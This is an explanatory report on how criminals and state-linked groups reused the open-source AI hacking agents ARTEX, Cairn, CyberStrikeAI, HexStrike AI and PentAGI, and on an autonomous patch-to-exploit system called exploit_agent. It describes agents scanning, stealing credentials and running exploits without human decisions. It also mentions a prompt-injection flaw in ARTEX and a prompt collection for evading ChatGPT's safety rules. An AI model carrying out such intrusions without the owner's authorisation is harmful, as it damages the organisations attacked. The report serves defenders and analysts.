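# Criminal Reuse of the Open-Source AI Penetration-Testing Agents ARTEX, Cairn, CyberStrikeAI, HexStrike AI and PentAGI

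## What is an AI penetration-testing agent?

An AI penetration-testing agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses hacking tools and runs them against a computer system with little help from a person. Security professionals use these agents to look for weaknesses in systems whose owners have asked them to. Five of them, ARTEX, Cairn, CyberStrikeAI, HexStrike AI and PentAGI, were free for anyone to download, and in 2026 criminals and state-linked groups used them to break into organisations without permission. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, names all five in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). It uses "agentic offensive framework" to mean software that lets AI models plan and carry out the steps of an attack with hacking tools. By November 2026 CISA had responded to "numerous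 incidents" involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure.

The programs automate penetration testing, a job that people were doing long before language models existed.

### The penetration test

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system, carried out with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines it as an attempt to breach the system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". The centre's *CHECK penetration testing* compares it to a health check at the doctor's, which can catch high blood pressure before it does harm.

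Much of the work therefore happens before the attack begins. *Pre-engagement Interactions*, a section of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), a manual written by experienced testers, describes what the testers and the customer must agree on. The contract sets the price and dates, and the scope lists the addresses and systems the testers may attack. Separate rules of engagement cover how they may attack, including at what hours, whether they may try to fool staff with fake emails, and whether they may overload a service to see if it fails. The testers must also check that the customer owns everything in the scope. If the customer rents its web server or email from other firms, the testers need those firms' permission too. The attack may begin only after the customer has signed a document called the Permission to Test. *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, published by the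 UK government, adds a rule for government departments that outside testers must agree to stop at once if they disrupt the service.

The attack runs in stages. During reconnaissance, the testers collect what they can about the target from outside. Radack (2008) summarizes the testing manual of the US standards institute NIST in *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, and lists public registration records, the internet's directory of domain names and newsgroup postings among the places to look. The testers then search for flaws with scanning programs, which list the machines that answer, the services they run and the known weaknesses of those services. Because scanners make mistakes, the testers try the weaknesses out. This stage is called exploitation, and an exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of a flaw.

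Post-exploitation is whatever an attacker does after getting in, such as stealing passwords and moving to other machines. Testers do this to learn how far a real intruder could get, often starting with an ordinary user's rights and trying to obtain an administrator's. Testers who reach private data should prove they had access to it without taking any. PTES suggests a screenshot that shows how the database is organised but no customer's details. The final step is writing the report the customer pays for, which ranks the weaknesses by how severe they are and how easily someone could exploit them.

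Without signed permission, most of this work is a crime, although reading public records is still legal. Under section 1 of the UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function with the intention of gaining access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows that it is. The offence does not depend on whether the attempt succeeds, whether it causes damage or which tools are used. The U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* uses a similar test, covering access "without authorization or exceeding authorized access". A tester who honestly believes that a machine is on the agreed list lacks the knowledge that section 1 requires. Under PTES, testers should still confirm who owns each target before they start, and consider the legal consequences if a machine they have broken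 into turns out to belong to another organisation, such as a hospital.

### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it can describe a network scan but cannot perform one. With tool use, developers give the model a list of tools and a description of each. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the surrounding software runs that tool and adds the result to the model's next input.

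An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until it reaches the goal or something stops it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, from six cybersecurity agencies in five countries, similarly defines an agent as a system that relies on a language model to reason, plan, decide and act by itself. Agents use the same loop for hacking as for other tasks, such as booking flights or fixing bugs.

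The framework is the software around the model. *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, by Justin Elze of the security-testing company TrustedSec, divides the work among the model, the framework and the deployment. The model reasons and proposes actions. The framework supplies the tools, runs them and keeps track of what has happened. The deployment, which is the particular server and accounts the agent is set up with, provides the access. A change in any of the three can change the outcome, so the framework's name alone reveals little about how capable a particular run will be. An incident report that names ARTEX but not the model therefore omits important information.

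Several frameworks use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Without a shared standard, connecting five AI programs to twenty tools takes a hundred connectors, one for each pair. With a shared standard, each program and each tool needs only one connector, for a total of twenty-five. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), by the Talos threat researchers at the networking company Cisco, reports that HexStrike AI works with any AI program that supports MCP, including ordinary coding assistants. ARTEX lets its operator, the person who gives the framework its target and goal, add any compatible set of tools.

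All five programs are open source, meaning that their publishers released the source code, the text programmers write, for anyone to read, change and share. Anyone may make a fork, an independent copy that they can develop and publish separately. Forks are normal and mostly useful, since they let others continue developing software when its first developer loses interest. They also prevent a publisher from fully withdrawing a program. *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the Chinese security company ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version in November 2026 after attackers abused it, but the independent forks stayed online.

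### One shop, tested twice

An invented example shows what the loop changes. A small pottery shop hires a tester, Nadia, to find out whether an outsider could reach its customers' orders through the website. The owner has signed a valid contract.

Nadia first works with an ordinary chatbot. She describes the job, the chatbot suggests a step, she carries it out with her own tools and types back what she found. It takes seven suggestions:

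1. List the web addresses that belong to the shop. There are three: the shop, a login page for email, and an old test copy of the site.
2. Find out what software each address runs. The test copy is years out of date.
3. Scan the test copy for known flaws. The scanner returns two warnings.
4. Check the first warning. It is a false alarm.
5. Check the second. It is real: a forgotten backup file is open to the whole internet.
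6. Look through the file. It contains a password.
7. Try the password on the live shop. It works, and the account can open the customers' orders.

Nadia makes two decisions for each of the seven suggestions, whether to act on it and what to tell the chatbot about the result. She also chooses the target and goal at the start, and decides at the end that the evidence is good enough to stop, which brings the total to sixteen decisions. The decision at step 7 is the most serious, because she would be using a password from a test copy to get into a live business's system, so she rereads the contract first.

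Nadia then repeats the job with a framework. She enters the shop's address and the goal, and starts the agent. It lists the addresses, identifies the software, runs the scan, discards the false alarm, finds the file and tries the password. Nadia later reads the findings and decides whether they are valid. The tools, flaw and password are the same as before, but she makes only two decisions and the agent makes the other fourteen.

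The exact figures are specific to the invented case, but the pattern is general. Counted this way, a test that takes *n* suggestions requires 2*n* + 2 decisions from a person working by hand, but only two from a person using the framework, whatever *n* is. With a hundred suggestions, the person working by hand would make 202 decisions and the person using the framework would still make two.

Two is also a minimum, and a careful professional will exceed it. As TrustedSec points out, the operator must still decide which questions the agent may pursue within the scope and how much evidence is enough. Someone reread the contract before step 7 only because Nadia had written into the goal what the agent may do with passwords. An intruder has no contract to check, so two can be enough.

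Attackers have long automated their work with scripts, which are lists of instructions that a computer follows in a fixed order. A script could have done the first three steps of Nadia's test and given her the two warnings. It would have stopped there unless its programmer had foreseen that this site would have this file with a password in it. TrustedSec says the new part is what happens after the first scan, when a person used to have to follow up each odd result and often did not bother. Agents do not always follow up well, and one can spend a long time and a lot of its operator's money chasing the false alarm at step 4.

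The subtitle of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026), "From Prompting to Autonomy", refers to this drop from sixteen decisions to two. Google's researchers wrote that attackers had "moved beyond simple prompt-based LLM [large language model] interactions", in a passage that appears in Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals*. Prompting is Nadia's first method. By 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described intrusions in which attackers had used the second.

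### Dual use

The CPS, the public prosecution service for England and Wales, reminds its lawyers that some programs are dual-use, meaning they have a legitimate function but can also be used to commit crimes. Many ordinary objects, such as kitchen knives, are dual-use too, but the legitimate and criminal uses of these frameworks are unusually similar.

Suppose nobody had hired Nadia, but she typed in the same address and the same goal. The agent would go through the same seven steps and reach the same customers' orders. A signed document in the shop's office made the first run lawful, but nothing in the address, the goal or the website's replies shows whether that document exists. An operator can type that the owner has agreed even if it isn't true. A publisher could build in a check, such as requiring operators to prove that they control a website before the agent will touch it. But anyone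 can publish a fork of open-source software without the check, so it would bind only the people who choose to keep it.

Defenders also struggle to tell a penetration test from a break-in, because the two look alike. The UK government's *Vulnerability and penetration testing* suggests that departments can add their testers' addresses to a trusted list so that staff don't mistake the test for a genuine attack. In a covert test, senior management has given permission but the IT staff don't know about it. Radack explains that some organisations therefore appoint a trusted third party to check whether an attack is real before the staff respond.

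Lawmakers have therefore focused on intent. The Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on computer crime, requires its members to outlaw making or selling programs "designed or adapted primarily" for such crime, if the maker or seller intends them to be used for it. ARTICLE 19 (2022), a freedom-of-expression organisation, notes that the same provision protects tools for authorised testing. Under that wording, publishing a framework for professional testers appears to be lawful even if some criminals download it, though national laws differ.

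### The five programs

- ARTEX, which a developer using the name Autumn-27 published in July 2026, takes a target and an objective from its operator, splits the objective into tasks with a planner agent and hands the tasks to worker agents, as Cisco Talos describes.
- Cairn is among the "AI-backed penetration testing platforms", in the words of Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, that the US authorities have seen in attacks on government bodies.
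- CyberStrikeAI, the program that ThreatBook discontinued, likewise uses AI agents to automate stages of an attack.
- HexStrike AI brings a large collection of existing hacking tools within reach of whatever AI program its operator already uses, by way of MCP.
- PentAGI has a web page on which the operator can watch the agents and see their chain of attack as a diagram, and Cisco Talos counted more than 700 instances, or running copies, that anyone could reach over the internet in November 2026.

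## What did Google report, and do others confirm it?

In the autumn of 2026, Google published three reports on hackers' use of AI agents. Together, they linked four of the five programs to attackers. Government agencies and other security companies confirm the central finding, that attackers use such agents in real break-ins, and several have seen ARTEX or Cairn themselves. There is less evidence on PentAGI. Google's most striking claim, that hackers have run an attack with no human involved, rests on its own investigation.

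### September: attackers build their own agents

The reports come from Google Threat Intelligence Group, a team that tracks hackers. The team draws on Google's own services and on the work of Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins for customers.

On 8 September the team reported that attackers were moving from asking chatbots for help to setting up agents. CyberInsider, a security news site, summarises the main example, from the second quarter of the year. A criminal broke into an organisation's cloud account and built a group of agents there from an AI coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents scanned for weak systems, collected passwords and fixed problems themselves as they went. The attacker built and launched the operation in less than six hours, and it captured thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations.

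Google's researchers also found a program called Recon on a command-and-control server, which attackers use to send orders to machines they have broken into. Recon could sort and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including logins for AI services. Separately, a China-linked espionage group had tried, but not managed, to design an agent that would study a target and decide what to do next.

CyberInsider's account mentions none of the five programs. The main example also predates July, when ARTEX was released, so at least one criminal had put together a working team of agents before anyone could download ARTEX.

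Google also said in its September report that it had not seen attackers use agents to find and exploit zero-days from start to finish. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix.

### October: ARTEX gets a name

By 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant had written *ARTEX and Friends* to advise defenders after recent intrusions that used agentic frameworks. In the introduction, Google's group recalls that in September only "forward leaning adversaries" were beginning to use agents. The two reports came out less than eight weeks apart.

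The title and summary of Google's report name only ARTEX and refer to the other tools as "similar agentic pentesting frameworks". Three days after the report, Jones (2026) wrote in *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe* that researchers had tracked growing use of ARTEX and other frameworks. CISA published its list of all five tools a month after Google's report.

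### November: Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI

Google Threat Intelligence Group published the third report, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, on 16 November. Cox (2026) writes in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* that the Google report names Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI. CISA lists HexStrike AI, but Cox does not.

Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns*, quotes Google's researchers as writing that hackers' use of AI "has reached a critical inflection point". The attackers they saw using the open-source programs did more modest things than that phrase suggests. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, gives the fullest account. One attacker used Cairn during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Another built a customised platform on top of PentAGI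 and used it from late August to early October to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for weaknesses.

Scanning is only the third of the seven steps in Nadia's test of the pottery shop. An attacker who scans a company is looking for a way in and may not find one, and Riley mentions no break-in through the PentAGI platform. He describes attackers using the open-source frameworks for separate steps of an intrusion, which suggests that people or other programs did the rest. Accounts of the Cairn case differ in scale, with Riley describing one intrusion and Geller a campaign against several aerospace organisations.

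Google also reported that a China-nexus group was building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage. China-nexus is the security industry's label for activity it links, with varying confidence, to Chinese state interests. The project resembles the failed attempt in the September report, but it's unclear from the press accounts whether the same group was behind both. The five public programs are only part of what Google is tracking, and a group with enough skill doesn't need them.

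Agents use a lot of computing power, which some attackers steal. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that hackers broke into companies' cloud accounts and ran AI systems there at the owners' expense. Some victims faced charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and in the worst cases the total reached $1 million.

### exploit_agent

The November report's main finding concerns a different program, an AI system called exploit_agent. Google's researchers found it on an exposed server, along with data its operator had taken from victims.

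The system takes advantage of how companies repair software. When a company fixes a flaw, it publishes a patch, a new version of the code. Anyone who compares the old and new versions can see what changed, and often work out what was wrong. Customers who haven't installed the patch still have the flaw. Skilled attackers have long compared versions by hand. According to Riley, exploit_agent used several language models to compare versions of popular web applications continuously. When it identified a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it automatically.

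The operator of ARTEX or PentAGI names a target and the agents look for a flaw in it, whereas the operator of exploit_agent could let the system find a flaw first and then use it against anyone who had not yet installed the patch. Other programs on the same server guessed passwords and installed webshells, small programs that let an intruder control a website remotely. One of them deleted rival attackers' webshells, which no customer would hire a penetration tester to do.

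The method sometimes works. Riley reports that after two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software became public in late August, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, attackers hit hundreds of organisations, probably also with the help of language models. The results were worse for PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that hundreds of supposed exploits, probably written by AI, appeared within days of two PHP patches on 21 October, but most of them did not work.

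Google's analysts attribute exploit_agent to Russian speakers because of Russian comments in its code. One comment, in a configuration file, tells the user to enter the keys for the system's AI services "right here, not in the chat". The comments are decent evidence of the language of whoever wrote or adapted the code, but weak evidence of nationality, because people in many countries speak Russian and attackers can copy code or plant a misleading comment. Google's researchers did not name a group or a state. They concluded from the victims' data that the operator was most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education.

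### How much of a first is it?

Otto quotes Google's researchers as saying that attackers had, for the first time, used such tools "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation" with no human in the loop. Otto's own summary goes further, describing a cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish without a human. The quoted words cover finding and exploiting a flaw, but not post-exploitation. The server held programs for searching a victim's network, but a person could have started those by hand.

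The evidence for the narrower claim is good but incomplete. Stolen data on the server shows that somebody used it in successful attacks. It is harder to establish how many of those attacks exploit_agent carried out alone, and Matthews notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. A person also had to set up the system and enter the keys, and may have chosen the French websites.

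The claim also does not contradict what Google wrote in September. According to CyberInsider, Google had not then seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of *zero-days* (previously unknown flaws). By design, exploit_agent works from patches, so the flaws it exploits already have a fix. Google's team thinks attackers may prefer such flaws because a patch gives a language model a limited amount of code to study.

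A year earlier, in November 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed what it called the first reported AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. By its account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. Anthropic's and Google's claims to a first can both be true because they describe different things. The operation Anthropic reported extended to stealing the victims' data, but people made the main decisions. Google's claim for exploit_agent covers a shorter part of the attack, in which no person made the decisions.

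A Cisco Talos post from 13 November, three days before Google's report, further complicates Google's claim. Talos researchers wrote that they had already "seen full automation of the attack chain" by AI frameworks, including one called Hephaestus. They also predicted that future versions would probably move through a victim's network and steal data without help, so their "full" chain seems to exclude those stages too. There is no agreed list of the stages an attack must include, or agreed definition of a human decision, so which claim came first matters less than the trend. Within a year, the leading accounts went from describing a handful of human decisions per campaign to describing none during the break-in itself.

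### Twenty-two zero-days

Otto reports that Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers were exploiting in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025.

That is a large increase. If zero-days appeared independently at a steady 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 440 months. But they aren't independent, because one attack can use several. In late August, attackers used the two PaperCut flaws as zero-days, one after the other in the same attack, so a single campaign may account for two of the 22. The count also includes only zero-days that somebody catches an attacker using, so more or better investigators would raise it even if attackers did nothing new.

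Even if attackers really did use twice as many zero-days, the count does not show how they found the flaws, and ARTEX's release the month before is not enough reason to credit the five frameworks. exploit_agent usually targets flaws that already have a patch, which are not zero-days, so that work would not add to the total. When Google published its September report, a week after August ended, it had still not seen attackers automate zero-day attacks from start to finish. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's team, told Newsweek that attackers mostly "are still going after known, unfixed issues". AI may well have helped some people find some of the 22, for instance by reading code faster than they could, but showing that would take evidence about each flaw, such as an attacker's notes or chat records.

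### What other investigators have seen

CISA provides the strongest official confirmation because it responded to incidents itself. Its alert cites Google's October report as further reading, so the shared term "agentic offensive framework" doesn't show that the two reached their views independently. The incidents are better evidence, but CISA doesn't say how many there were or when they happened, describe any of them, or identify which programs were used against which victims. "Numerous" could mean a dozen or several hundred. A spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected.

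More detail is available on ARTEX and Cairn, from several organisations that each observe attacks themselves. Sabin (2026) collects their findings in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*. The FBI and Amazon both reported attacks with ARTEX, and the security company CrowdStrike saw one group use it against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Palo Alto Networks, also a security company, reported that Chinese-speaking hackers had used Cairn in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. Google, which reported Cairn's use in the aerospace sector, is therefore not the only company to have found hackers using it. These companies sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to publicise the threat, but the FBI sells nothing and its warning agrees with theirs.

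Other governments have confirmed that AI agents are attacking organisations in their countries, though not always with these five programs. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, collects their statements:

- Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre said in late November that it had confirmed its first attacks in which an AI agent helped carry out the intrusion. They affected organisations and operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors.
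- Italy's cybersecurity agency described a campaign with six agents, one of which gave out tasks and checked the results while the other five did the hacking. They compromised large numbers of systems within hours. The attackers ran them through DeepSeek Harness, a framework that is not among CISA's five.
- Canada's government said on 30 November that it had discovered agentic activity of its own, and that it might take some public web pages offline while it installed patches.

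The Italian case involved a different framework, so it supports the general claim that agents can carry out several stages of a real attack but adds no evidence against ARTEX or PentAGI in particular. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cybersecurity agency, warned of "an avalanche of new cyberattacks" if autonomous attacks become cheap. In the United States, the FBI began a public campaign called Countershift to help organisations prepare for intrusions and report them (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). The campaign shows how seriously the authorities take the problem, but it doesn't measure how widespread the problem is.

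Talos had reported something similar before any of Google's three reports. On 20 August its researcher Joey Chen described UAT-10147, a group of Chinese-speaking criminals who attack government, media, technology and gaming organisations. According to a summary by ReversingLabs, a software security company, the group breaks into vulnerable web servers, steals data and manipulates search-engine results for money. It used publicly known flaws, some more than ten years old, and had AI write several programs to automate the work and a guide to exploiting the flaws. Chen called this a move towards "semiautonomous offensive orchestration", a term that allows for some human involvement.

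The group's list of targets in that case contained roughly 170,000 web addresses. This is the figure most likely to mislead, because one organisation can have hundreds of addresses, and being on the list does not mean that the group attacked an address or got in. The summary names none of the five programs, but like Google's September report, it shows criminals setting up their own AI assistance.

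Sabin mentions an autumn attack in which an unknown group infected about 178 major websites, including those of the BBC and Zoom, in less than a day through a service they all used. AI did not appear to be involved. An attack's speed and number of victims are therefore not enough to show that an AI agent carried it out. Investigators need more specific evidence, such as a copy of the framework on the attacker's server or the framework's records of what its agents did.

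### Why 700 running copies are not 700 attacks

Talos's count of more than 700 PentAGI instances measures how many machines answered with PentAGI's control page, which is not that kind of evidence. Talos's researchers found the machines by searching for the page's title on Censys, a service that maps the machines anyone can reach over the internet.

The page does not show what its owner is doing. Some instances will belong to professional testers with signed contracts. Others may belong to students, people who installed the program out of curiosity and forgot about it, or researchers running decoys to see who attacks them. A machine can also show the page without any agent running behind it.

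The count also misses attackers, because a careful criminal would hide the control page from the Censys search by keeping it off the public internet or changing its title. An intruder could use one hidden copy against 200 organisations without adding to the count, while a training company that left ten copies visible during a class would add ten without attacking anyone. The number of visible instances could therefore rise while attacks fell, or the reverse.

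The 700 instances show that PentAGI is widely used and that many of its operators are careless about who can see their control page. Google's November findings include only one attacker who used software built on PentAGI, and that attacker was scanning. To link the instances to attacks, investigators would have to trace hostile traffic back to particular machines.

### Criminals and state-linked groups

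Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that Google has seen both state-linked groups and criminals adopt multi-agent systems. Talos says ARTEX's users are largely financially motivated criminals and China-nexus groups, and Cox describes the same mixture. Talos also found a varied collection of other hacking tools on servers linked to ARTEX, as one would expect if many unrelated people were using it.

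"Largely" is not a count, and the two groups can overlap. "Criminal" describes a motive and "China-nexus" describes a connection to a state, so evidence for one does not rule out the other. The language people use is not enough to establish either. The members of UAT-10147 speak Chinese, and Talos classes them as criminals. Sabin calls the people who used Cairn against 19 organisations Chinese-speaking, which by itself does not connect them to a government. The Russian comments in exploit_agent likewise do not, by themselves, establish a motive or a connection to a state.

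Public frameworks also make it harder to identify attackers by their tools. When a group writes its own hacking tools, investigators may recognise their distinctive traits from one attack to the next, but everyone who downloads ARTEX gets the same program. Its author, Autumn-27, writes in Chinese, so investigators can't use Chinese text that comes from ARTEX itself to identify who is running it.

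The choice of victims is better evidence of motive. A group that spends weeks on defence companies and never asks for money is probably spying, while one that goes after banks and cryptocurrency firms probably wants to steal. But both can use stolen passwords, and their attacks can look the same in the first hours. Spies and thieves may differ more in how much attention they can tolerate. Hultquist told Sabin that autonomous attacks create a lot of suspicious activity, which makes them easier to detect. A thief may only need to steal something valuable before defenders react. Spies usually want to stay hidden for months, so being easy to detect should be a bigger problem for them. However, Hultquist warned that state-backed hackers might also use such agents to disrupt critical systems before anyone could step in.

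Many criminals are still learning to run the frameworks. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told CyberScoop that people on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors and offering to work for free in exchange for lessons. He is watching for services that would run the agents for paying customers. Investigators who traced an attack to such a service would find the seller's server, but might not learn whether the customer was a thief or a spy.

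## Who publishes the five tools, and how do they spread?

Developers published at least four of the five programs on GitHub, under account names such as Autumn-27 and 0x4m4. Once a program is public, other people usually soon share copies of it. ARTEX's author and CyberStrikeAI's owner have both taken their code down, but copies of both programs are still online.

| Framework | Publisher | First published | Language | Licence | Popularity | Status in late 2026 |
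|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | Autumn-27 | July 2026 | – | – | Over 1,400 exposed instances (November 2026) | Withdrawn by its author; copies circulate |
| Cairn | – | By August 2026 | – | – | – | In use by attackers |
| CyberStrikeAI | Ed1s0nZ, then ThreatBook | 8 November 2025 | Go | – | 7,400 stars, 1,300 forks (October 2026) | Open version withdrawn; forks remain |
| HexStrike AI | 0x4m4 | – | – | – | – | Public |
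| PentAGI | VXControl | 6 January 2025 | Go | MIT | 18,500 stars, 2,500 forks (July 2026) | Public |

A dash marks an unconfirmed detail. Go is a general-purpose programming language, and MIT is a short licence that allows almost any use.

### Stars and running copies

GitHub users can star a project, which bookmarks it and adds one to a public count. PentAGI had 105 stars in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, and 18,500 by July 2026, according to DEV.co's *pentagi*. Stars measure attention better than use, because people can star a tool they never run, and criminals who do run it have good reason not to star it.

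The tools rank differently by number of running copies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported on 9 November 2026 that researchers had found more than 1,400 exposed ARTEX instances. That is twice the number of PentAGI instances that Cisco Talos counted the same week, although ARTEX was four months old and PentAGI twenty-two. The ratio is rough because the two searches may have worked differently. The headline's "leaked" is misleading, since ARTEX's author published the code deliberately and operators left their own running copies open to the internet.

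TechRadar reports that at least a tenth of the ARTEX instances, or 140, were running alongside other malicious tools. That is better evidence of hostile use than the number of instances alone, but it isn't proof, because the programs Cisco Talos found beside ARTEX include GoPhish, which professional testers also use to send staff simulated phishing emails.

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre said in late November that the number of AI agents reachable over the internet had "almost doubled" since October, according to The Hacker News.

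### ARTEX and Cairn

Autumn-27 designed ARTEX for authorised security testing, according to Cisco Talos, and attackers were using it within weeks of its release. Talos's researchers think forks and copies "almost certainly" helped it spread from one group to another. The French technology site Developpez.com reported in *ARTEX* that Autumn-27 had since removed the code from GitHub, but that people were still sharing it widely.

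By December the program was also associated with another account, BaaRai. Ransomfeed's *ARTEX Prompt Injection consente il dirottamento del worker di penetration testing* describes a flaw in "BaaRai ARTEX" version 0.7.0 and earlier. It is unclear whether BaaRai is Autumn-27 under a new name or someone else who took over a copy. An investigator therefore needs the account and version number as well as the name "ARTEX".

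Cairn is harder to trace. The attacks that Palo Alto Networks reported show that it was available by August 2026, but not who wrote it. The name doesn't help much, because "cairn" is an ordinary English word that unrelated software projects also use.

### PentAGI and HexStrike AI

PentAGI is the oldest of the programs whose creation dates are known. VXControl, the account that publishes it, created the project ten months before CyberStrikeAI appeared and eighteen months before ARTEX. The project has its own website and discussion groups on Discord and Telegram. DEV.co lists a release as recent as 29 May 2026.

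VXControl's *PentAGI* describes the intended users as "information security professionals, researchers, and enthusiasts". An enthusiast may have no customer and therefore no signed permission. The security warning in the installation instructions concerns the operator's own computer, where a careless setup could give other users too much control. Help Net Security's *PentAGI* presented the program to the industry as a way to automate work that testers had long coordinated by hand.

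The MIT licence lets anyone use, change, republish or sell the program, as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice. It has no clause about hacking. Attacking a company with PentAGI is illegal, but it doesn't violate the licence, so VXControl couldn't sue the attacker for breach of licence. Other open-source licences don't forbid criminal use either, because the usual definition of open source rules out restrictions on what people use a program for.

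VXControl once took PentAGI's source code offline for an unrelated reason. It wanted to check that the tool contained no code under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. VXControl promised to restore access within a week, in a notice that survives in an independent copy of the project's GitHub page.

The GitHub account 0x4m4 publishes HexStrike AI. New users can adopt it easily because they can connect it to an AI coding assistant they already have.

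### CyberStrikeAI changes hands

One developer in China, who uses the name Ed1s0nZ, started CyberStrikeAI, which combines more than 100 security tools. Its project page included a warning to "use CyberStrikeAI only on systems you own or are explicitly authorized to test", but The Hacker News observes that this did little to stop attackers.

ThreatBook, a security company founded in 2015 with offices in Beijing, Singapore, Hong Kong and the Gulf, announced on 30 September 2026 that it had bought CyberStrikeAI. *ThreatBook acquires CyberStrikeAI in red team push* (Veloso, 2026) gives the company's figures at the time, which were more than 6,600 stars and use in more than 2,300 networks. The network figure is hard to interpret because Veloso does not explain how ThreatBook counted the networks, and the company had just bought the product and was preparing to sell a version of it.

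ThreatBook promised to keep the free version available and to add controls against misuse. It also planned a paid edition that would run inside the customer's network, log everything the agents did and let the customer set permissions for each action. ThreatBook's founder, Xue Feng, argued that such capabilities "should not be confined solely to cybercriminals" and state-backed hackers. The company launched RedAgents, its own penetration-testing product, on 16 October, according to ThreatBook's *News Releases*.

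Eight weeks after announcing the purchase, ThreatBook withdrew the free version and limited the paid one to verified enterprises. By 10 October people had already made more than 1,300 forks, according to an archived page that The Hacker News cites.

### Does CyberStrikeAI's developer have ties to the Chinese government?

Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* concludes that Ed1s0nZ "has some ties to the Chinese government", based mainly on the developer's public activity on GitHub. Team Cymru, a security company that studies records of internet traffic, completed its assessment in late February 2026, seven months before ThreatBook bought the program.

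On 19 December 2025, six weeks after publishing CyberStrikeAI, Ed1s0nZ shared it with the Starlink Project of Knownsec 404, which is part of the Chinese security company Knownsec. More than 12,000 of Knownsec's internal documents had leaked late that year. According to The Hacker News, the research company DomainTools concluded that Knownsec secretly worked for China's army and its Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. But Knownsec also does business as an ordinary security company, and a developer might show it a new tool just to gain users. The posting shows that Ed1s0nZ wanted the project to include CyberStrikeAI, but not that Knownsec asked for it, paid for it or used it.

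The better evidence is a line Ed1s0nZ added to the profile on 5 January 2026, claiming a second-level individual prize for contributions in 2024 to the CNNVD. The Ministry of State Security oversees the CNNVD, a national database of software flaws. Earlier research by Recorded Future, another security company, found that the database takes longer to publish severe flaws than mild ones. Such a delay would give the ministry time to use the severe flaws before publication.

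If the award is genuine, Ed1s0nZ probably reported flaws to a body that an intelligence service oversees. That is a real connection, which the developer disclosed, but an independent researcher who sent in bugs could also have received the prize. The prize was for 2024, before CyberStrikeAI existed, so it can't have been a reward for writing the program.

Ed1s0nZ later deleted the line. Team Cymru first describes the deletion as "potentially" an effort to cover up the connection, but by the end of its assessment treats it as a sign of "an active effort to obscure these state ties". Nothing between the two passages justifies the stronger wording. Ed1s0nZ might have deleted the line to hide something, or might only have noticed that foreigners were reading the profile.

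Ed1s0nZ's other programs are evidence of the developer's interests more than of any employer. The Hacker News lists ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and a collection of prompts for getting around ChatGPT's safety rules. The same account offers a tool that puts invisible watermarks in documents and another that warns companies when their databases expose personal details. Many security researchers have a similar mixture, and none of it points to a government.

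The evidence supports the claim of "some ties" if that means contact with organisations close to the state, but it does not establish that the government directed or funded CyberStrikeAI.

Team Cymru also says Chinese state-sponsored groups are likely to use the program. That may well be right, but the developer's contacts are weak evidence for it, because any group can download open-source software, whoever wrote it. The company's data on users is mixed. Between 20 January and 26 February 2026 it saw CyberStrikeAI running at 21 internet addresses, of which nine were in mainland China, six in Singapore, one in Hong Kong, and the other five in the United States, Japan and Switzerland. The Swiss address is the one that Team Cymru connects to a known attack, and the attacker was probably a Russian speaker.

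The closest Ed1s0nZ has come to replying is a general statement on GitHub that "everything shared here is purely for research and learning", which does not address the award or Knownsec. ThreatBook's argument for the purchase, as Veloso reports it, is about giving defenders the same capabilities as attackers, and it does not address the award or Knownsec either.

### How copies travel

The simplest way to copy a tool is to fork it on GitHub. Most people who fork a tool change little or nothing, but some adapt it, so two forks of the same tool can differ considerably after a few months.

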